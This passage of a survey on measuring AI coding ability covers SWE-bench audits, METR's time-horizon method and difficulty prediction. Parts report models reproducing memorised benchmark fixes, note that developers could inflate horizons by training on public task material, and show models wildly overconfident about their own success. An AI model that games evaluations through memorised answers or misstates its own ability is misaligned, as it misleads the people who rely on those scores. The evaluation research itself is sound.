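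OpenAI went further in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution need not share. One bug report asked the code-checking tool Pylint to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the report never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed before the tests began.
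- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The first signs of contamination came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the instructions didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

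OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and solution from its identifier alone. This shows that the models had seen particular problems before, but not how many points each gained as a result.

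OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company later audited Pro and withdrew the recommendation. About 30% of Pro's 731 public problems were broken.

### When 90% is a perfect score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, and the tests for 50 of them reject every correct solution. A perfect programmer would score 90%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the faults would think that score could still rise by ten points, and an item response model would give the 50 faulty problems the highest difficulty estimates. Anyone who selects a "hard" subset by estimated difficulty will include them.

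If the tests instead accept one correct solution in five, the perfect programmer passes about ten of the 50 and scores about 92%. Chance would then affect the ranking, because the gap between two perfect programmers' scores would have a standard deviation of four problems, or 0.8 percentage points. That is half the spread of the top five in Vals AI's test of SWE-bench Verified.

Leaked solutions can lift a score above the maximum a model could reach fairly. If all 82 of the faulty problems in OpenAI's audit were impossible to solve fairly, the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 problems in Vals AI's test, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. It could have solved some of them fairly, because a good guess or a close reading of the project's conventions can satisfy some of the tests, and OpenAI described the problems as "extremely difficult or impossible".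 Memorised fixes are another obvious explanation, and there is no way to tell from the score how much each contributed.

Removing faulty problems can change both scores and ranks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) rescored public SWE-bench Verified results without the problems its automatic audit had flagged. Removing the problems with major faults raised the score of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also removing those with minor faults raised it to 90.8%. Removing both groups raised the score of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 by 11.9 points, but the agent still fell three places, to 15th.

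On SWE-bench Pro, repairs removed most of the apparent headroom. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) discarded 89 problems and repaired 391, leaving 642. The systems it tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the new set. On a hard subset of 51 problems, their scores still ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the best system failed only one.

### What human review costs

When every model fails a problem, the response matrix contains no evidence about the cause, so someone has to read the problem, its tests and the attempted solutions. The same is true when every model passes, because the matrix doesn't show whether the tests were weak. With only a few frontier models, most of the problems that matter fall into one of these two groups.

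For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged problems, or about two hours per problem. They tested each repair by having someone write a new solution without seeing the old one. At that rate, reviewing all 66 problems in Terminal-Bench 4.0 would take about 130 hours, and probably more because its problems are longer. For a benchmark this small, reviewing every problem is more practical than running 60 models to decide which ones to review. Statistics save far more work on a large collection like Land and Bikel's, where they reduced about 21,000 questions to 874.

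AI agents can do part of the reading. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 problems. Investigator agents then examined them, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each problem separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken problems, and the engineers found 249. They disagreed most about tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents and researcher in 4.1%.

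Human reviewers miss faults too, including the 82 in SWE-bench Verified. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that reviewing a benchmark once, before release, isn't enough. New models find valid solutions that the original reviewers didn't anticipate, and these can reveal that a test is too strict.

### The case for publishing every result

Outsiders can look for faults only if they can see which models passed which problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish these results together with the problems and the models' answers. Their collection, OpenEval, has more than eight million results on over 225,000 questions from 64 datasets. They point out that school testers routinely try out questions and examine the results before using the questions in an exam.

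The main objection to open benchmarks is that they leak into training data, and some researchers want developers to encrypt them. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the data, and that open results let more people detect leaks. Their argument is stronger for publishing results than for publishing problems. A table of passes and failures contains no solutions, so a benchmark's owners could publish it and keep the problems private. Outsiders could then find suspicious problems, but only the owners could inspect them.

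Liu and colleagues could study SWE-bench without running any models because its maintainers publish every agent's result on every problem, but the records were otherwise poor. Only 61 of the 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified named a single model in a usable form, and the researchers had to match many of the models to their scaffolds by hand. With better records, each new model would add a row to the table of results, and anyone could check whether newer models had begun to solve the problems that the previous generation could not.

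## Using human working time as the measure of difficulty

An evaluator can measure how long a problem takes a person before any AI model solves it. METR uses human working time to compensate for the shortage of frontier models. It pays skilled people to attempt the same problems as the AI models and takes the logarithm of their working time as each problem's difficulty. The response model then estimates only the AI models' abilities, which are expressed in minutes and hours.

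### A response model with difficulties from people

METR calls its problems tasks. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula for the chance that an AI model completes one:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the AI model's time horizon and β is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the problem. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

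h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the formula predicts that it will complete 98% of one-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. A slope of 1 would have put the 80% horizon at three hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

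METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, so a new model's estimate doesn't depend on how many others have taken the test. Because difficulty is measured in human working time, a task that every model fails still has a difficulty, and the scale stays the same when stronger models are released.

To measure difficulty by human working time, METR has to assume that tasks taking people the same amount of time are equally hard for AI models, apart from random variation. It also needs enough timed tasks near each model's level and accurate times for them.

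### Tasks, times, weights and intervals

METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are very short software actions, 157 come from a collection of longer software tasks called HCAST, and five are AI research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. Human working times range from one second to more than 20 hours.

To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement.

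The people METR hires don't know the task's code or background beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, though someone who worked on that code every day might need much less time. METR also requires each task to be a single coherent piece of work. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

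Because tasks in a family resemble each other, METR gives each one a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For the uncertainty, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw families at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way, and within each task draw attempts.
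3. Recompute the weights and fit the curve again.
4. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons.

The resulting intervals account for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve.

When METR (2026) moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it could compare horizons for the same AI models on two overlapping suites. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with their intervals.

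| AI model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

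The time-horizon intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly overlap. METR bootstraps each model independently even though both attempted the same tasks, so comparing them directly on those tasks would be more precise than the intervals suggest. Still, time horizons were designed to track progress over years, and they are imprecise for ranking two current leaders.

### How the suite ran out of long tasks

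Few tasks were near the level of the best AI models even in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar material, even by accident.

Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR acknowledged at the release that the latest AI models failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that it had to build much longer ones.

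Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the upper end of the interval was above 60 hours, twice the length of the suite's longest task. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

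Fisher information explains why the intervals are so wide. Each result gives at most β²/4 units of information about ln h, which is 0.09 when the slope β is 0.6. If all 31 long tasks exactly matched an AI model's horizon and each counted as one independent result, the total would be 2.8 units and the standard error 0.60. The 95% interval would then run from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. The shorter tasks narrow the interval somewhat.

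Timing people gives a finite difficulty to a task that every AI model fails, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. An AI model that completed every task in the suite would still have an infinite horizon, however long people had taken.

### Why a failure on an easy task raises the top estimate

With so few long tasks, the longest horizons depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which must also fit the short tasks. Frontier models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, but a steep logistic curve predicts almost no such failures. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as one with a predicted probability of 50%.

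The fitting program avoids the penalty by fitting a flatter curve. Suppose an AI model completes 70% of four-hour tasks. A curve through this point reaches 50% at 9.3 hours if its slope is 1, and at 16.4 hours if its slope is 0.6. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are hardly any results for very long tasks to contradict the flatter curve.

Barry measured the effect by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. This hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

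METR's software made the same problem worse until March 2026 because it penalized steep slopes. METR had not intended the penalty to have a noticeable effect, but removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The 80% horizon has a related weakness. METR noted in January that its logistic curve has only two parameters and can't fit the top and bottom separately, so an AI model that improves on tasks at its 20% horizon can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR suggested replacing the logistic curve with a monotone spline, a flexible curve of smoothly joined pieces that never rises as tasks get longer. It had kept the simpler curve partly to make the method easy to understand.

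Barry tried about a dozen alternatives. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, like the upper limit in the four-parameter formula. Others used curves with thicker tails, gave all AI models the same slope, or averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable versions gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Most gave recent AI models a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's curve did.

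To choose among them, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. Giving each respondent a separate slope added noise that outweighed the benefit, and Lord made a similar argument for using Rasch's formula in small samples.

### What public tasks and uncertain times do to one estimate

The analysis also covers a problem that no choice of curve can solve. METR has published the instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out these tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most AI models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

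Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. For example, Opus 4.6 completed one RE-Bench task in every run, while Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation, which the RE-Bench tasks require. Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

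Human times are also imprecise. From tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the typical time for such people. Expert estimates are less precise, with 80% within a factor of four. An expert's estimate has a standard error of 1.05 in log time, which is equivalent to about 0.6 logits at Opus 4.6's slope. Results from five frontier models with known abilities would locate a problem's difficulty to within 0.9 logits at best, so an expert's estimate is perhaps a little more precise than those results.

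Random errors in the recorded times bias results at the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest times are disproportionately those whose times are too high by chance. An AI model that completes them therefore looks more capable than it is. Lower down, errors in both directions flatten the curve of success rate against task time, which reduces the 80% horizon.

Barry estimated the effect of noise in the human times with a method called SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates the trend back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%. The extrapolation is shaky, because adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

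| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Times above eight hours cut to eight | 10 to 11 h |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with correction for noisy times | 5 h 20 min |

Every row except the first is lower than METR's figure, though Barry finds that reasonable choices generally give results within the published interval. The results suggest that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the suite's tasks that take a person a working day, and that "12 hours" was probably too high.

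Tasks with the same human time can also differ in how hard they are for AI models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Hard tasks lower the 80% horizon more than easy ones raise it. The principle is right, but a tenfold error is hard to reconcile with Barry's results. METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length together, so the curve's flatter slope already reflects some of the spread in difficulty. Barry's simple averages of observed success rates need no assumption about the spread, and for Opus 4.6 they were among the methods whose 80% horizons differed by only a factor of two.

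### Whether difficulty rises evenly with time

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. They used the logistic curve with a shared slope as the baseline, and then replaced the logarithm of time with a monotone spline f, the same for all AI models:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β f(log₂ t)

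The spline converts human working time into difficulty for AI models, and the data determine its shape. Barry's monotone splines did not outperform the logistic curve, probably because each AI model had its own spline.

Their second version is an explanatory response model, in which human time helps to predict a task's difficulty without fixing it completely:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − βb, where b = f(log₂ t) + u + e

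The term u is shared by all tasks in a family, and e is the individual task's deviation from the difficulty its length and family suggest. Both follow bell curves around zero. A one-hour task can therefore turn out harder than most others of that length if AI models keep failing it. To get a horizon, the researchers average the chance of success over all the difficulties a new task of a given length might have, and find the length at which that average is 50%.

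This version also uses a beta-binomial distribution for repeated runs. If an AI model's runs on the same task were independent, they would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

In both versions, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

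To compare predictions, the researchers divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used 12 measures of accuracy, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions did better than the baseline on all 12. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, it was too small to distinguish from zero. For the strongest AI models, the three curves nearly coincide.

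The flat stretch therefore affects the account of past AI progress more than the present ranking, but another could occur among longer tasks. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the line to stay straight beyond that. If difficulty hardly rises between one week of work and three, a small improvement could triple the best horizon.

They also found that abilities from the explanatory version, once rescaled to a different zero and unit, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched the explanatory version's own time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be better described as a chart of Rasch ability marked in hours. Pass-and-fail results from 26 AI models contain nearly all the information about which model is better and by how much. Human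 times provide the unit, which Epoch AI's capability index lacks, and can substitute for additional respondents when an evaluator has only a few.

Human working time predicts AI success better for some kinds of work than for others. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which it hardly predicted success on video-understanding tasks, and another that found a weak relationship across a broad range of office work. The relationship is stronger for coding, but an evaluator who adds human times to a new coding benchmark should check that it holds there before reporting results in hours.

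### From fitted difficulty back to human time

Timing people is slow and expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reversed the procedure. They estimate difficulty from AI models' results and convert it into human time:

1. Combine AI models' results on several benchmarks into one response matrix. Theirs included METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and 51% of its cells were filled.
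2. Fit the two-parameter formula by MCMC to get each problem's difficulty b. If an AI model attempted a METR task several times, count it as a success when at least half the runs passed.
3. On METR's tasks, fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of human time from b.
4. Use the line to convert the difficulties of all the other problems into minutes.

The straight line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and each unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26. This good fit is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, because that stretch is only part of the tasks' range, which runs from seconds to many hours.

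The predictions are better tested on problems whose human times were not used in the fit. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges from competitions, they explained 45% of the variation in how long the first successful team took, and 92.3% of them were within a factor of two. On SWE-bench Verified, they matched the annotators' rough time categories more closely than estimates made by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from the problem descriptions. *BRIDGE* used the fitted abilities to estimate a best 50% horizon of about two hours and a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original figure of seven months.

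*BRIDGE* needs results from many AI models, however, so it faces a shortage of models that METR's method avoids. The researchers left out the Cybench challenges that no AI model had solved because their estimated difficulties were unreliable, although human times for those challenges would be the most useful at the frontier. The method works well for estimating approximate times for an old benchmark that many agents have taken, but people still have to do the problems in a new and very hard one.

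### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR replaced its exhausted task suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports results on tasks relevant to AI research and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the best time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

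Timing four people on each of 31 tasks that take 40 hours would require almost 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Expert estimates would be quicker to collect, but they were already less accurate than measured times for shorter tasks.

Length also seems to become a worse guide to difficulty as tasks grow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game, work that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Those projects have very clear specifications, and an agent can test its work as it goes.

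AI models do worse on tasks where a program can't check the answer. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap to training, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

These results suggest that a response model should include a second ability. An evaluator could time people on both kinds of task, but an hour of well-specified programming and an hour of research judgement would differ in difficulty for the same AI model. Open-ended work also can't be graded automatically, so people have to grade every attempt as well as provide the baseline times. A coding benchmark avoids the grading problem by leaving such work out, so its time horizon describes only programming that tests can check.

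### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the most recent examination of the human times, estimated how uncertainty about how long people take affects both METR's time horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Individual horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty widened their intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. METR also averages only the successful attempts, leaving out people who worked on a task and failed. Accounting for those failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of Barry's corrections lowered them.

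*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% threshold over the same period. The measure is reasonable for estimating when AI models match people, but it depends on knowing how often people fail, and a contractor who gives up on a long task may have had no reason to continue rather than been unable to finish.

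The doubling time depends only on ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every task's recorded time by the same factor does not change it. If every recorded time were half the true one, correcting the times would double every horizon, but the horizon would still take the same number of days to double. In item response theory, such an error shifts the zero of the difficulty scale without changing its unit.

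An error in the recorded times that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short relative to the easier ones. Suppose each recorded tenfold increase in length is really a 16-fold increase for a typical professional. The horizon would then be growing about 1.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and a doubling time of 131 days would become about 109. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for records of who attempted which tasks.

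## Predicting difficulty from the problem's text, code and tests

Timing people on long problems takes thousands of hours, and running agents on them is expensive too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) reports 28,801 runs on 639 candidate problems during the production of Terminal-Bench 3, at a logged cost of $105,933. A designer could save much of that cost by estimating a problem's difficulty before any agent attempts it, using only the instructions, tests, reference solution and surrounding code.

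Difficulty predictions rely on problems that agents have already attempted. If calibrated problems with long, scattered solutions tend to be hard, a new problem with such a solution is probably hard too. A regression combines many such patterns into one predicted difficulty.

### The two-stage procedure

Ge and colleagues, whose scaffold experiment came up earlier, also built a difficulty predictor for coding problems. It works as follows:

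1. Fit Rasch's formula to a table of results, then freeze the abilities θ and difficulties b.
2. Describe each problem j by a list of numbers fⱼ, its features.
3. Find the weights w and the constant c that minimise Σ(bⱼ − w·fⱼ − c)² + λ‖w‖². The first term is the error in reproducing the frozen difficulties. The second penalises large weights, so that the regression doesn't fit accidents in the data.
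4. For a new problem with features f, predict the difficulty b̂ = w·f + c. Rasch's formula, with b̂ in place of b, then gives each agent's chance of success.

The features come from two sources. One is an embedding, the long list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text internally. The researchers gave an open model the instructions and the reference solution, followed by a question about how hard the problem is for a coding agent, and used the embedding instead of an answer. The other is a set of 15 features graded by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 12, including how much specialised knowledge the problem needs and how complex the fix is, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 explored the code without solving the problem and graded the other three, including the size of the codebase and how spread out the fix is.

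The researchers tested the predictor on new problems from a benchmark used to fit the regression, and then on whole benchmarks that were not used to fit it. They again scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

| Test | No problem features | Embedding | Graded features | Both | Fit that had seen the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
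| New problems, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New problems, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New problems, GSO | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New problems, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

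GSO tests whether agents can make programs run almost as fast as an expert's version. For new problems, the "no problem features" column uses each agent's average success rate, which treats all problems as equally hard. For unseen benchmarks, it uses the language model's success rate on the other benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the features close 54% of the gap between that baseline and the fit that used the results, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 they close only 30%. The rest of the gap reflects information about a problem that is in the agents' results but not in its features. On unseen benchmarks, adding the embedding to the graded features made predictions worse, probably because the regression had learned the style of particular benchmarks. Ge and colleagues call their predictions for unseen benchmarks a "coarse first estimate". The reported accuracy of even these predictions may be slightly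 too high, because the researchers chose the 15 features by hand for being useful across all four benchmarks.

### How much of the score comes from difficulty

A predictor can reach an AUC of 0.7, well above chance, without using any information about the problems. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so differences in agent ability are enough to rank many successes above failures. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, which covers 5,230 problems from 17 benchmarks, reports an AUC of 0.715 when every problem is given the same difficulty and 0.806 when each problem is given the average difficulty of its benchmark.

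The baselines of Ge and colleagues guard against this for new problems. For unseen benchmarks, the comparison is harder to interpret because the predictor also had better estimates of the agents' abilities than the baseline did. Agents' success rates on SWE-bench Pro give 0.656 without any problem features, which suggests that at least 0.04 of the predictor's 0.696 comes from predicted difficulty, but perhaps not much more.

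*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* uses a stricter measure, the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within a benchmark. The correlation was 0.399 when the regression was trained on other problems from the same benchmarks and 0.225 when it was not. This means the predictor ordered about 68% of pairs of problems correctly in the first case and 60% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

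Those predictions used descriptions of the problem and its environment, but not the reference solution. The most useful single kind of feature was a small language model's uncertainty about each next word as it read a line of reasoning about the problem. Predictions from embeddings alone had a correlation of 0.107, and 0.017 on unseen benchmarks. The lack of a reference solution may partly explain why these results differ from Ge and colleagues' results.

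### Which features matter

Ge and colleagues added the material for their graded features one source at a time and measured the AUC on new problems.

| Material available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Plus surrounding code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Plus tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
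| Plus reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The tests helped predict difficulty most on SWE-bench Verified, which is consistent with the finding that many of its tests require details missing from the instructions. The reference solution helped most on GSO, where the instructions contain little information about how to speed up the program. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, nearly all the predictive power came from the instructions, though its grading prompt also included the author's label of easy, medium or hard.

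Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) computed features without a language model in a much larger study, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* It covered 45,769 problems that one agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted about five times each. They used 54 properties of the reference patch, the repository and the instructions to predict whether the agent would solve each problem at least once, and obtained an AUC of 0.863. Differences in ability between agents can't have contributed to this figure because there was only one agent, so treating all problems alike would give an AUC of exactly 0.5.

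The three most influential features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the distance between edits. Patch features alone reached 0.846 and repository features alone 0.839. Instruction features, such as pronouns per sentence and clause nesting, reached only 0.599. They mattered more for medium-difficulty problems, where the structural features were inconclusive.

The high score for repository features may be inflated. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by problem, and the problems came from only 1,553 repositories, so most repositories probably had problems in both the training and test sets. The regression could then have used size and layout to tell repositories apart and fitted the agent's success rate on each one. Testing on new repositories would show how much of the 0.863 depends on this overlap.

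A problem's size also only partly predicts its difficulty. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) distinguishes a terminal problem's depth from the amount of work it requires. Among the solved problems in Terminal-Bench 2.0, deeper problems had lower pass rates even after accounting for the amount of work, with a rank correlation of −0.49. A designer who selects problems by patch size may therefore get longer problems that are no deeper. The difficulty labels given to generated problems when they were created barely tracked pass rates.

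### Amortised calibration

The regression approach comes from work on question-answering benchmarks. Ordinary calibration needs results for every new question, so the work grows with the size of the question bank. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead learn a function that predicts a question's difficulty from its text. They call this amortised calibration, because the work of learning the function is spread over all later questions.

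The main technical difference from Ge and colleagues' procedure is the lack of a freezing step. In the likelihood, b is replaced by f(e), the difficulty predicted from the question's embedding e. The program adjusts f directly to make the observed answers as likely as possible. The researchers trained f on 172 language models and 22 datasets, once for each dataset and once for all of them together. It predicted right and wrong answers about as well as ordinary calibration did.

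For coding problems, adding to this method's original input improved its predictions. Ge and colleagues got an AUC of 0.755 on SWE-bench Verified with an embedding of the instructions alone, and 0.824 when they added the reference solution.

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. On average, the requested difficulty differed by only about 0.15 from the difficulty their own predictor assigned to the new question. A generator can learn to write questions that the predictor rates as hard but that aren't actually hard, so a designer should check a sample against real results.

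### Asking AI models and experts directly

A simpler approach would be to ask a language model how hard a problem is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models of early 2026 forecast their own success on 100 SWE-bench Pro problems. Each model could read the code but not run or change it.

| AI model | Actual success rate | AUC of its forecasts |
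|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 |

Each AUC covers a single agent, so 0.5 is chance. With 100 problems, even the two better AUCs are barely distinguishable from chance. Gemini's average forecast was 99%. All three models forecast the same outcome for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found the same overconfidence on 1,140 short Python problems, although most of the models tested could tell solvable from unsolvable problems better than chance.

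Studies in other subjects differ on whether language models can recognise the hardest questions. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models recognised the hardest tasks in a graduate economics exam, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks had little relation to their own success. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), which used questions from a reading and writing test for people, all the language models struggled to label the hard questions. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, perhaps because it found most of the questions easy.

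Grading features and then fitting a regression avoids part of this problem. If the grader rates every problem one point too easy, the constant in the regression absorbs the error. The choice of grader can still matter. On GSO, Ge and colleagues' combined predictor had an AUC of 0.804 with grades from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.701 with grades from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 result was slightly worse than using no features. On the other three benchmarks, the choice of grader changed the AUC by 0.02 or less.

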